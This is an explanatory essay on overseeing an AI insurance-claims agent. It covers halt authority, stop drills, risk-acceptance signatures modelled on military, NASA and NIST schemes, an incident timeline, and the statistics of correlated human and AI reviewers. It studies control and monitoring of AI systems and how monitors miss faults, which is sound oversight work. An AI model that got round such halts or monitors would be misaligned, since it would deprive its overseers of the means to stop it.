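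The largest survey on the subject covered more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries in 2010. EHS Today's *A Study of Safety Intervention* (2011) reports that 97% had a company policy allowing them to stop unsafe work, but respondents stepped in for only 39% of the unsafe acts and conditions they saw. Asked why they hadn't stepped in, about 25% said the other person would become defensive or angry, and about 20% said it would make no difference. Both answers had some basis in experience. People reacted defensively to 27% of interventions and angrily to 16%. They carried on in about a fifth of cases, and went back to the unsafe behaviour later in more than half.

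The survey relied on employees' accounts of their own behaviour. The consultancy that ran it also sells training, and concluded that employees lack the skills to intervene well. A second training firm, VitalSmarts, surveyed 1,600 people in 2009 and found that only one in four spoke up about unsafe conditions, according to ISHN's *Report reveals five threats to workplace safety* (2010). Both surveys found that people often stay silent, but neither is good evidence that training would change this.

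*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) points to a different remedy. It reports a three-month field study at a water company, where Havinga rode along with six repair crews. The crews often stopped work and treated this as routine. Operators who worked alone handed over at least part of almost half their jobs, usually to a crew with better equipment or more people, and nobody asked them to justify it. Safety checklists, by contrast, led to a stop only once in the observed work, when a job turned out to be inside a railway corridor and needed a rail observer. Crews skipped requirements that they believed no crew could meet, because the next crew would face the same conditions.

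Havinga and colleagues doubt that stop-work policies and assertiveness training are the best way to help workers stop unsafe work, and suggest giving them another way to get the job done. Their evidence comes from six crews at one company, which is too little to settle the question. In an earlier paper, *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) also found that stopping depends on circumstances as well as individual willingness. But according to Havinga and colleagues, the workers in that research found formal policies useful because they could cite them as the reason for stopping.

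The insurer can both give the risk officer a written right to halt the agent and keep a team of claims handlers ready to take over. The officer can cite that right to justify a halt, and the team can process claims while the agent is off. Without the team, a halt would leave 10,000 customers a day waiting, so the officer will hesitate to order one.

People also need to know that they are allowed to act. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston. Perez recounts that riders passed the man for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone pressed the stop button within about two minutes. Two accidents cannot prove that the campaign caused the faster response, but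 it was inexpensive to try.

### The stop button in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a system it classes as high-risk, such as certain systems used in hiring, be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state (European Commission, *Article 14*). They must also be able to interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much.

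The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postpones the obligations for high-risk systems, including these duties. Companies also need a way to show that they comply, but standards to guide compliance testing were still in development in April 2025, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

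Perez argues that the Act poorly connects the technical means of stopping a system with the authority to use them. The provider must build the stop function, and the organisation using the system must arrange human oversight and suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a risk. But the Act does not specify who may order the halt, what evidence they need or when the system may run again. When an AI system is spread over several companies, the party with the legal power to stop it may lack the technical means, and the party that first sees the danger may have neither. Perez examined 40 laws, frameworks and other instruments on AI and found binding requirements to stop systems in only seven. None covered how to coordinate a halt, what evidence to preserve and when operation may resume.

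Perez also tested the argument on 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harm. In 972 of them, about 80%, nobody stopped the system. In 340 of these, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but Perez judges that 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority for it and 126 lacked the technology. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system. The rest came from companies, infrastructure providers, courts and government agencies.

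The split between 506 and 126 is uncertain. Two AI models classified the incidents and agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of cases, after which Perez resolved the disagreements. Perez also counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps by convention, and acknowledges that the result depends heavily on this choice. The database collects things that went wrong, so it probably misses many cases where someone stopped a system before it did harm.

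The pattern reverses for systems that act with little supervision, where Perez found that 30 of the 35 gaps were technical and only five were legal. Of the 30 technical gaps, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. Six is too few to conclude much about a system that pays insurance claims, so the finding is weak evidence that the insurer should worry more about building a working stop than about who may use it.

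A company can create the same mismatch internally. If the insurer's rules let the risk group halt the agent but only the engineers have the password, in practice the group still needs the engineers' permission. The engineers should give the risk group its own credentials for cutting off the agent's access. Those credentials should only allow the group to stop the agent, so that a thief could use them to cause an expensive interruption but not to pay out money.

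### Stop drills

Someone with written authority to stop the system and a working password may still not manage it when the need arises. Pilots face a similar problem with go-arounds, in which they abandon a landing and climb away. Although pilots regard go-arounds as normal, Blajev and Curtis note that they are rare in practice, that experience with the aircraft affects how well pilots perform them, and that training does not adequately cover many of the difficulties. The difficulties also depend on when in the approach the go-around begins. The insurer should therefore practise different kinds of stops, at different times and with different people on duty.

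A first drill can use a copy of the agent working on invented claims. The risk group cuts the copy's access while some claims are half finished, and the engineers check what keeps running. This check can reveal a payment scheduled an hour earlier or a forgotten second copy of the agent. Once the stop works on the copy, the insurer can try it on one type of policy in the live system, and then on the whole live system for half an hour. Each drill would cost about 4,200 dollars, so twelve a year would cost about 50,000 dollars, less than the cost of 20 minutes of a real fault.

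During a live drill, someone outside the building team should record when the alert arrived, when a person opened it, when that person ordered the halt and when the last payment left. The bank's record is the best source for the payment time, because the agent's own log may show nothing after the halt even if money is still moving. The claims handlers should also take over some cases, since a halt that stops the agent may still leave customers with nobody to decide their claims.

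An announced drill tests only whether the stop mechanism works, because everyone knows they are supposed to stop the agent. To test whether people will use their authority, the risk group's manager can plant a convincing alert without telling the officer on duty. The company should agree beforehand how long the resulting halt may last and who can call it off. It should also hold some drills when the usual officer is away, because the deputy's password may have expired.

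Even twelve successful drills in a row leave considerable uncertainty, because a stop that failed 22% of the time would still have a 5% chance of producing that record. More frequent drills reduce this uncertainty, but staff who see a planted alert every week may start to assume that the real one is another exercise. The insurer can run the technical tests often, since repetition does not change how software responds, and hold the surprise drills a few times a year.

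## Signing for the risk that remains

Even with good alarms and a well-rehearsed halt, the insurer's agent will still make some costly mistakes, and the head of claims has to sign for that risk.

### What the signature covers

A signature is of little use unless the record shows what the signer accepted. A complete record states the approved use, the known faults, the estimated size of the risk, the safeguards that estimate depends on, the expiry date, and the findings that would cancel the signature.

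The size of the risk is the hardest entry to fill in. The insurer's engineers can combine the error rates they already have with assumptions about cost and delay, and the model-risk group can check the result:

- Serious errors on single claims: the agent makes one a day and the two checks miss 19% of them, which leaves about 69 a year. At 20,000 dollars each, they cost 1.4 million.
- Systematic faults that the alarm catches: about 1.6 a year. If each runs for two hours before the halt, at 167,000 dollars an hour, they cost 0.5 million.
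- Systematic faults that the alarm misses: about 0.18 a year. If each runs for three days, at 4 million dollars a day, they cost 2.2 million.

The total is about $4.1 million a year. The missed faults account for more than half of it, although they would occur only about once every five and a half years. The chance of going three years without one is about 58%, so seeing none in the first three years would be weak evidence that the estimate is too high.

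The completed record might look like this:

| Entry | The insurer's record |
|---|---|
| System | Claims agent, with the version numbers of the model and its written instructions |
| Approved use | Deciding and paying car and home claims; staff approve any payment above 50,000 dollars |
| Known faults | Seriously mishandles one claim in 10,000; misreads handwritten invoices more often than typed ones |
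| Estimated loss | 4.1 million dollars a year on average, including customers' losses; 40 million if a fault runs unnoticed for ten days |
| Safeguards relied on | Two checks on every claim, a daily recheck of 100 claims by staff, the risk group's power to halt the agent |
| Risk group's opinion | The error rates are sound; the three-day figure for missed faults is a guess |
| Accepted by | The head of claims, by name, with the date |
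| Expires | Six months after signature |
| Cancelled by | A new model version, a new power for the agent, the loss of a listed safeguard, three systematic faults in a quarter, or a test in which the checks catch fewer than 70 of 100 planted errors |

People must be able to tell whether a cancelling event has happened. If the estimate is right, three systematic faults would occur by chance in only about one of every 90 quarters, so they would be good evidence that the head of claims accepted a larger risk than the record describes. Likewise, checks that catch 81% of errors would catch fewer than 70 out of 100 errors in well under 1% of tests.

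### Why the business owner signs

The head of claims can exclude a type of policy, pay for more checks or return the work to human staff, and their department benefits from the agent's speed. They can therefore weigh the loss against the benefit and change how the agent is used if the loss is too high.

The engineers can estimate how often the agent fails, but they have no authority to decide that faster payments are worth 4.1 million dollars a year. If they signed, they would also be judging their own work, and every alert they later read would count against their decision.

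The risk group would face a similar conflict. An officer who accepted the agent's risk in March would have to admit a possible mistake in order to halt the agent in April. The head of claims could also answer awkward questions by pointing out that the risk group had approved the agent.

The head of claims has the most to gain and may therefore accept too much risk, especially as wrongly refused claims make the department's figures look better. The insurer can reduce this problem by having other people prepare and check the risk estimate, including customers' losses in it, and referring large risks to someone more senior. The risk group can still halt the agent after the head of claims has signed.

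The risk group's power to halt the agent needs a limit, however. If the group halted the agent whenever it disliked a risk that the head of claims had properly accepted, it would in effect be making the acceptance decision. It should halt the agent when new evidence appears or someone breaches the conditions of the acceptance, and take disagreements about the accepted risk to the next level of management.

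### The US military's rank limits

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, requires the appropriate official to accept a system's known risks before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to them. The military has since issued an amended version, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023).

Under the 2012 text, engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the possible accident and by its probability. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost at least 10 million dollars, critical if it could cost at least 1 million, and marginal if it could cost at least 100,000. Other injuries and environmental damage also count towards these ratings. The two ratings together give the level of risk:

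| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Under the standard, a hazard that could cause a catastrophe is rated at least Medium risk unless engineers eliminate it. Training and warnings can make an accident less likely, but they do not count as eliminating the hazard.

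A separate instruction sets the rank needed to accept each level of risk. Under its 2015 version, the manager of a weapons programme could accept Medium and Low risks. Serious risks required acceptance by an official at the level of programme executive officer, who typically oversees several programmes, and High risks by the senior acquisition executive of the service or agency.

Before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk, a *user representative* must formally agree. The representative is a command or agency that represents the system's users or, during tests, is responsible for the people and equipment exposed. It must be equivalent in rank to the official who accepts the risk, which makes it harder for that official to overrule an objection by seniority alone.

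Software does not fit the matrix well. The Department of Defense says the failure probability of a single software function is hard to determine and cannot be based on historical data. Engineers instead combine the severity of a possible accident with the amount of control the software has, and the result determines how thoroughly they must analyse and test the software. If they skip the work required for the most critical software, they must record its contribution to the risk as High. The programme manager then has to pay for the missing work or prepare the case for accepting a High risk.

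This rule is useful for AI because it stops a manager from treating a lack of test results as a lack of risk. The insurer has a record of errors from 10,000 claims a day, which gives it a better basis for estimating probabilities than a new weapons programme has. But a new model may fail in different ways, so the insurer's signature lapses when the model changes.

### NASA's acceptance, concurrence and consent

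NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022) assign each decision to accept a risk to one responsible person instead of a committee. For a project, that person is normally its manager. The manager signs a record of the technical case, the assumptions, the criteria for acceptance and the combined effect of the risks. Accepting a safety risk also requires a finding that the project has done everything practical to reduce it.

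A *technical authority*, a specialist who oversees projects independently, must then state whether they agree. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* list three, for engineering, safety and health, and trace the arrangement to a recommendation from the Columbia space shuttle accident investigators. The technical authority considers whether the case is sound, whether the manager has the authority to accept the risk, and whether the risk is acceptable. A technical authority who disagrees on any of these points must send the decision up one level of management.

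When a decision puts astronauts or pilots at risk, their official spokesperson and their supervisors must formally consent on their behalf. A manager therefore cannot accept a risk to the crew just because a specialist agrees with the calculations.

NASA's third question for the technical authority is whether the project has struck the right balance between safety, cost and schedule. The answer gives NASA a second judgement on that balance, but it also leaves the specialist somewhat less detached, because someone who has signed a statement that a risk is acceptable has a reason to defend it later, even though the manager made the decision. At the insurer, where the risk group must also be ready to halt the agent, the group could instead answer only the first two questions and record any objection on the third. The head of claims would then have no formal second opinion on the balance, so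 large risks would need a more senior signature.

NASA's rules also make an organisation that takes delivery of a system responsible for its outstanding risks, including those the supplier had already accepted. In the same way, an insurer would still have to decide whether to let an AI model refuse claims, even if the model's developer had judged it safe enough to sell.

### The authorising official in federal computing

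US federal agencies follow a similar procedure for computer security and privacy. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) gives the decision to an *authorising official*, a senior official who formally takes responsibility for operating a system. This person can delegate the preparatory work but must personally accept the risk.

The authorising official usually controls the system's budget or is responsible for the work it supports. NIST suggests that organisations align this role with the business owner's, and the system owner's role with the developer's or programme manager's. The same person cannot be both system owner and authorising official for one system. This is close to the insurer's arrangement.

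At CMS, the agency that runs the US Medicare and Medicaid health programmes, the authorising official is the chief information officer rather than a business owner. This official probably knows more about computer security than the manager of a health programme, but less about what patients would lose if the system stopped.

The authorising official receives a package with a summary, the security and privacy plans, the assessors' findings and a list of planned repairs with deadlines. They can refuse permission to operate, or attach conditions such as fewer users, restricted functions or extra monitoring. Permission usually has an end date, which the official can bring forward if they become more concerned.

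The authorising official also decides how independent the assessors must be, within the limits of law and policy. This is a weakness if the official wants the system to run. At the insurer, the chief risk officer, rather than the head of claims, could choose who checks the estimate.

### When monitoring reopens a signature

An expiry date on a risk acceptance is little help if a fault appears a week after someone signs it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary Code of Practice for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, ties monitoring more directly to the original decision to accept the risk. Measure 8.1 covers who is responsible inside the company, and other measures cover what the company must record and when it must reconsider that decision.

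Before releasing a model, the developer writes a report that justifies why its serious risks are acceptable. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. After release, the developer monitors the model for evidence that bears on the justification. Under Measure 7.6, it must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Examples include:

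- One of the listed conditions has occurred.
- The model has gained new abilities or tools, or people use it in a materially different way.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
- New research suggests that the original tests were materially inaccurate.

For the update, the developer repeats the risk assessment but can reuse parts that are still appropriate. If it deliberately changes a model already on the market, it must finish this work before releasing the change. It must give the EU's AI Office access to an updated report within five business days of confirming it. For its most capable models, it must also provide an update at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed.

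The mention of similar models is valuable because it lets a company learn from another company's accident. If a rival's claims agent used the same model and began to misread policies, the insurer should reconsider whether to accept the remaining risk before its own agent mishandles any claims.

But Measure 7.6 leaves much to the developer's judgement. The developer decides whether it has reasonable grounds, and it only has to finish an update prompted by monitoring within "a reasonable amount of time". A separate measure requires the developer to restrict or withdraw the model as necessary if the risks are no longer acceptable, but the developer may spend weeks deciding whether they are still acceptable.

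To reduce delay, the insurer should have the risk group, not the head of claims, decide whether a cancelling event has occurred. Once a signature lapses, the insurer should have a short fixed period to narrow the agent's use or obtain a new signature. If it does neither in that time, the risk group must halt the agent. If the event also suggests a fault that is doing harm now, the risk group should halt the agent without waiting for the period to end.

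### Signing without understanding

A head of claims may sign a forty-page file after reading only the summary. The signature then identifies someone to blame without improving the decision. Someone who approves hundreds of small risks a year will probably read each one even less carefully, so the company should group the minor ones. NASA likewise does not intend its formal process to apply to every minor risk individually.

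The signer needs to know which assumptions matter most, but not how the model works. In the insurer's estimate, missed faults run for three days. If they ran for ten, the expected loss would rise from 4.1 million dollars a year to about 9.2 million. A small error in the cost of a mistaken payment would change the expected loss much less.

Before the head of claims signs, the risk group could ask them to explain in their own words what would cause the largest loss and who would notice it. If they cannot answer, the group should explain the file again or send the decision to someone more senior. The check takes perhaps an hour every six months. It can reveal that a signer has not read the file, but not that they understand the risk and take it too lightly.

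### Endless renewals and split risks

A *waiver* is permission to skip a requirement. Suppose the insurer is short of staff and the head of claims waives the daily recheck of 100 claims for a month. If there is a 2% chance each month of a serious fault that the recheck would have caught, one waiver may be reasonable. Each monthly renewal form will also show a 2% risk, but if the waiver is renewed for 24 months in total, the chance of at least one such fault is 1 − 0.98^24, or about 38%.

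NASA treats a waiver that affects safety as a decision to accept risk, so it requires the same written case and concurrence. It applies the same rule when a project cancels a promised test. The insurer could also require each renewal to show the total time and risk since the first waiver, and a third renewal to go to a more senior manager. If the company no longer intends to do the recheck, it should reassess the agent without the recheck instead of renewing the waiver.

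NIST allows a permission to have no expiry date, and so no renewals, where continuous monitoring is good enough for the authorising official to keep judging the risk. The argument for this is that monitoring shows the system's current condition, while renewing on a fixed date can become a paperwork exercise. But an indefinite permission depends on the monitors, and the insurer's alarm misses one systematic fault in ten, so an expiry date at least makes someone review the system when no alarm has sounded.

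Rank limits also create a temptation to split a large risk into smaller ones that a junior manager can sign for. Suppose the insurer adopted the military matrix. A missed fault that costs 12 million dollars is catastrophic, and if it is likely to happen at some point in the agent's life, the risk is High. If the engineers instead record the fault separately for each of 15 policy types, each loss is 800,000 dollars, which is only marginal, so each risk is Medium. A much more junior manager can then sign for all 15, even though the agent is as dangerous as before.

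The insurer can counter this by applying the rank limit to the total risk each manager has accepted. NASA requires managers to track the combined effect of accepted risks and report each acceptance one level up, even when the technical authority agrees with it. The European Commission's Code also requires developers to judge each serious risk and the overall risk, with a safety margin for uncertainty.

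The sum of the average yearly losses does not show how bad one year could be. Fifteen unrelated faults would rarely occur together, but a single bad update could affect all 15 policy types on the same day. The risk group therefore has to look for shared causes as well as add up the entries.

### Risks to people who never signed

The head of claims can accept a loss to the company, but cannot consent on behalf of a customer whose valid claim the agent refuses. About $2.7 million of the $4.1 million in expected losses comes from systematic faults, which can leave customers without the money they need to repair a roof.

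The three American schemes only partly solve this problem. The military's user representative is a command or agency, so civilians who live near a test range have no representative of their own in that role. NASA's safety policy calls for consent from an official who represents those exposed to potential harm. For the general public, that official is NASA's Administrator, who heads the organisation creating the danger. NIST's authorising official must consider harm to individuals and other organisations, but does not need their agreement.

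One reply is that individual consent is impractical. An insurer cannot ask every customer to approve every update, and human claims handlers also make mistakes that customers never agreed to. The company can still tell customers that an AI agent decides their claims, let them choose a human handler, and offer a quick appeal. It can also pay wrongly refused claims with interest, which moves much of the loss back to the party that accepted the risk. These measures help less when customers do not realise that the agent made a mistake, so the company should search for affected claims itself.

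The insurer could also borrow the idea of a user representative by requiring a customer advocate to agree before it accepts a large risk. The advocate would have the same rank as the head of claims and no responsibility for the department's costs. An advocate on the company's payroll is a weak substitute for the customers, though. A consumer organisation would be more independent, but it would need access to confidential records and enough expertise to challenge the estimate.

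Compensation and opt-outs do not work for an AI model that could help someone attack a power grid, because the people at risk may never have used the model. The European Commission's Code requires the developer to describe whether outsiders, including governments, had any input into its decision to proceed, but leaves that decision to the developer. A legislature or regulator could set a limit on such risks that no company may exceed, regardless of who signs for them. This would give the public some say through its representatives, but officials would have to estimate dangers that developers find hard to measure.

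## From alert to restart: how the three owners hand over

A serious incident at the insurer requires the engineers, the risk group and the head of claims to act within a single day. The example below gives the time of each step in one such incident. The time limit for answering a page comes from Google, and the other limits are illustrative.

### One Tuesday at the insurer

At 8:00 the engineers give the claims agent new written instructions. The monitor normally flags about two claims an hour, but by 9:00 it has flagged 15, and 13 of them are refusals under one type of home policy. The rise sets off a serious alert, which reaches the on-duty engineer and the on-duty risk officer at the same time.

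The engineer has five minutes to answer. *Being On-Call*, a chapter in Google's handbook on running large online services, gives 5 minutes as typical for services that users depend on directly and 30 minutes for less urgent systems. On some of Google's teams, a second engineer receives any page that the first one misses. At the insurer, the deputy is called at 9:05 if the first engineer hasn't answered. If neither engineer has answered by 9:10, the risk officer decides based on the alert alone.

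Whoever answers opens a shared record, where everyone notes what they did and when. Google's *Incident Response* recommends keeping such a record, setting a clear line of command and declaring incidents early. The engineer then has until 9:30 to estimate the chance of a systematic fault. The new instructions could have caused the refusals, but so could Sunday's hailstorm, which brought in many unusual home claims. Two of the last ten clusters like this one were real faults, so the engineer puts the chance at 20%. Counting past cases helps the engineer avoid assuming that the week's fourth alert has the same cause as the previous three, a temptation Google describes.

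The engineer sends the risk officer the estimate, the claim numbers, the time of the update, and the alternative explanation. The engineer also suggests rerunning the refused claims under the old instructions, which could show which explanation is right. If no estimate arrives by 9:30, the officer treats the alerts as unexplained and halts the affected claims.

At 9:35 the officer stops the system from processing claims on that type of policy, which make up a tenth of all claims. A 20% chance is far above the stopping threshold, and the officer does not need to ask the head of claims. The officer tells the engineers and the head of claims what has stopped, and the claims handlers take over about 42 claims an hour. If neither the officer nor a deputy had acted by 9:40, software would have stopped the processing automatically. The system should keep processing the other nine-tenths of claims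 only if the chance that the fault affects them too is below about 5%, so the engineers check a sample of them within the hour.

The halt must not destroy the evidence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) recommends that a halt preserve the agent's state and that the log record when it happened and which condition triggered it. It also recommends that a governing body own the conditions for automatic halts, rather than leave them as numbers in a developer's code.

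By 11:30 the engineers have rerun the 13 refused claims. Under the old instructions the agent pays all of them, so the fault is real. The new wording defines flood damage so broadly that it includes rain coming through a storm-damaged roof. The engineers have to correct the wording rather than restore the old instructions, which would be quicker, because the update also reflects a change in the law that took effect that morning.

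The engineers must send the risk officer a progress report every two hours. The repair itself has no deadline, because a deadline would encourage a hasty fix. Google finds that an incident takes six hours of work on average, including the written review afterwards. If the engineers miss a report, the system stays halted and the officer calls their manager.

The engineer's shift ends at 14:00, in the middle of the repair. The eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations* requires US airlines to have procedures to ensure that work interrupted by a shift change is properly completed before the aircraft returns to service. The eCFR's offshore rules require everyone to know who is in charge at all times, including during a handover. The outgoing engineer therefore writes down what remains to be done and tells the risk officer which engineer is taking over.

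At 15:00 the engineers give the risk group the corrected wording, an explanation of the cause and their own test results. The risk group then runs a separate test, on the same principle as the airline rules in the eCFR, which bar people from carrying out required inspections of their own work. The test uses 300 past claims of this type that people have already decided correctly, and the agent wrongly refuses none of them. If the agent still wrongly refused 1% of claims, the chance of this result would be about 5% (0.99^300), so the true rate is probably below 1%.

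The risk group has until 17:00 to report. If it misses the deadline, the agent stays halted for these claims and the chief risk officer must find another checker. Without this rule, a slow risk group could keep the agent off indefinitely, costing the claims department about 830 dollars an hour.

The head of claims now receives the cause, the fix, the test results and the number of customers affected. An error rate of 1% would mean ten wrong refusals a day. Each costs about 12,000 dollars by the insurer's figures, so the daily loss could reach 120,000 dollars, six times the cost of leaving these claims with human staff. The head of claims therefore accepts the risk only if claims handlers confirm every refusal of this type for the first week. Checking about 100 refusals a day at 20 dollars each costs 2,000 dollars a day. If the fix has failed, the handlers will probably notice on the first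 day.

The earlier sign-off lapsed only when the model changed, so new instructions went live without anyone signing for them. The new sign-off also lapses when the instructions change. The head of claims signs at 17:45, and the engineers restart the agent at 18:00. Their software allows a restart only if both the risk group's report and the signature are on file. Without a signature by 18:00, the halt would have lasted overnight.

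The halt cost about 7,000 dollars, while letting the fault continue over the same hours would have cost about 1.4 million. The fault had already cost up to 264,000 dollars in the 95 minutes before the halt. Handlers can recover some of that by rechecking the 66 or so claims of this type that the agent decided in that time, about 22 of which it wrongly refused. If the hailstorm had been the cause, the rerun at 11:30 would have indicated this. The risk group could then have confirmed the result and let the agent resume under the existing signature, and the halt would have cost about 1,600 dollars.

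### Who decides, who advises and who is told

| Decision | Who decides | Who must be consulted | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is a fault? | Engineer on duty | Nobody | Risk officer |
| Should the agent stop, and for which claims? | Risk officer | Nobody | Engineers, head of claims, claims handlers |
| How should the fault be fixed? | Lead engineer | Claims handlers who know the policy | Risk group, head of claims |
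| Does the fix work? | A risk officer who did not help make it | Engineers | Head of claims |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Head of claims | Risk group | Engineers, internal audit |
| Should an appeal against a halt succeed? | Chief executive | Both sides | Board's risk committee |

One owner makes each decision. Darapaneni and colleagues publish a similar table for organisations that run AI agents. It makes a council accountable for spending limits and automatic halts, and makes both an AI governance officer and the engineers responsible for carrying them out. The table doesn't specify whether the officer or the engineers should act when a problem occurs overnight.

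The risk officer need not consult anybody before a halt, but may still ask the head of claims about the hailstorm.

Keeping someone available to decide at any hour takes a lot of staff. Google lets its engineers spend at most a quarter of their time on call, so keeping two on call around the clock at one site takes at least eight. A model-risk group may be smaller than that. The insurer could rely on the automatic halt at night and accept that some halts will be unnecessary, since no officer will be awake to judge whether the hailstorm or the update explains the alert.

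### Why one "no" stops the agent but one "yes" does not restart it

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways an organisation can combine the decisions of reviewers who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a *polyarchy*, one approval is enough. A hierarchy rejects more good projects than a polyarchy but accepts fewer bad ones.

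For the insurer, the "project" is letting the agent run. If either of two reviewers can stop the agent, it runs only when both approve, so the arrangement is a hierarchy in this sense. If both must agree to stop the agent, one reviewer's approval keeps it running, as in a polyarchy.

Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of real faults and wrongly stops 10% of sound systems, and that their mistakes are independent. If either can stop the agent, a fault gets through only when both miss it:

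- Missed faults: 0.20 × 0.20 = 4%
- False stops: 1 − 0.90 × 0.90 = 19%

If both must agree to stop, a fault gets through when either one misses it:

- Missed faults: 1 − 0.80 × 0.80 = 36%
- False stops: 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

The better rule depends on what each mistake costs. On the Tuesday of the incident, the chance of a fault was 20%, a day's fault would cost 4 million dollars, and a day's needless halt of one policy type would cost 20,000 dollars. The expected loss from both kinds of mistake is then:

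| Rule | Faults missed | Sound systems stopped | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 10% | 162,000 dollars |
| Either reviewer can stop | 4% | 19% | 35,000 dollars |
| Both must agree to stop | 36% | 1% | 288,000 dollars |

The advantage of a second reviewer's veto depends on having an alert. On an ordinary day, the chance of a fault is about 0.5%. If two reviewers examined the whole agent every morning and either could halt it, they would halt a sound agent almost one day in five. Because a full halt costs 200,000 dollars, the veto is worth having only when the chance of a fault exceeds about 2.7%.

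The insurer should also limit the power to halt an agent to a short list of named people, because each additional person with that power makes a mistaken stop more likely. Jefferson Lab's *Stop Work and Re-Start for Safety Program* gives everyone at the American physics laboratory the authority to stop work that appears hazardous. If ten people at the insurer each had that authority and independently stopped 10% of sound agents by mistake, at least one of them would stop a sound agent 65% of the time. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree, given that each extra evaluation costs money.

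By the same logic, a restart requires two approvals. By 11:30 the engineers knew the fault was real, so the insurer needs strong evidence that it is gone. Suppose one fix in ten fails. If one of the reviewers described above passes the fix, the chance that it is faulty falls from 10% to 2.4%, still well above the 0.5% threshold for stopping one policy type. A second, independent reviewer's approval lowers it to about 0.5%.

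The head of claims provides that second review only by examining the evidence, for example by having an experienced claims handler read a sample of the agent's decisions. If the head of claims relies on the risk group's summary, signing records who accepts the risk but leaves the chance of a faulty fix at 2.4%. This is another reason for handlers to confirm refusals during the first week.

*Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) notes that in 2012 Csaszar tested Sah and Stiglitz's predictions on mutual fund data. Choosing investments differs from halting software, but the same arithmetic applies as long as the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

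### Two reviewers with the same data

Mistakes are often not independent. If the engineer and the risk officer both read a log that leaves out the refusal letters, neither will see that the letters are wrong. Let m be the share of faults that each reviewer misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent mistakes to 1 for identical ones. The share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

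With m = 0.20, and the same correlation applied to false stops, the results when either reviewer can stop the agent are:

| Correlation | Faults missed | Sound systems stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 10% |

At a correlation of 1, two reviewers do exactly as well as one, but the insurer pays for both. Requiring both to agree gives the same 20% and 10%, so the voting rule no longer matters.

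Adding reviewers helps little when their judgments are correlated. *SoK* (2026), a paper on economic infrastructure for AI agents, gives a formula for this: n reviewers are worth n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.5, two reviewers count as 1.3, ten count as 1.8, and a group of any size counts as less than two.

The problem is severe when the reviewers are AI models, which the insurer might well use to check a fix. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. When they asked the same model repeatedly, the median correlation between its errors was 1.00, and a majority vote among three of its answers was barely better than a single answer. The correlation was about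 0.6 between openly available models from different families.

Li and Hai measure correlation between the scores they assume lie behind the votes, not between the votes themselves. On their scale, if two reviewers each miss 20% of faults and have a correlation of 0.6, about 10% of faults would get past both. That is still half of what one reviewer misses, so a second model from another family is worth having, but it helps much less than it would if the two missed faults independently, which would let only 4% through.

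Li and Hai also found that most of the benefit came from fitting the voting rule to how serious each of the two mistakes was. This cut the average loss on their scale from 60.25 under a simple majority to 52.50. Also accounting for the correlations cut it only to 50.77. Their tasks had known right answers, which an insurer does not have during an incident. Even so, an insurer that cannot measure how far its reviewers' mistakes coincide can gain a lot by letting either reviewer stop the agent when faults are expensive.

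*Decision System Engineering* (2026), which extends Sah and Stiglitz's model to reviewers with shared biases, treats the shared error as depending on which reviewers are grouped together. The insurer can therefore reduce it by choosing reviewers who use different sources. The engineer has the agent's log, while the risk officer can look at the bank's payments, customers' complaints and the claims that handlers recheck. The officer can also take a minute to write down an estimate before reading the engineer's 20%, so that the engineer's number doesn't become the starting point for both.

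### Appeals and overrides

Suppose that at 10:00, while the rerun is still inconclusive, the head of claims is sure the hailstorm explains the alerts and wants the halt lifted. Under the airline rules in the eCFR, only the inspection unit's own supervisors or a manager with overall responsibility for both inspection and maintenance may overrule an inspector. The equivalents at the insurer are the chief risk officer, who supervises the risk group, and the chief executive, who is responsible for both risk and claims. The head of claims can appeal to them but cannot lift the halt.

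The two sides should first agree on the facts. NASA (2023) has a procedure called Formal Dissent for disagreements that need a decision from higher management. Together, the parties set out the facts they accept and each side's position, reasons and recommendation, then present these to the next level up. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal further, if necessary to the head of the agency. At the insurer, one page would be enough to state the number of alerts, the time of the update, what each side believes, and when the rerun will finish. An executive with no knowledge of AI can follow that, and may decide to wait for the rerun.

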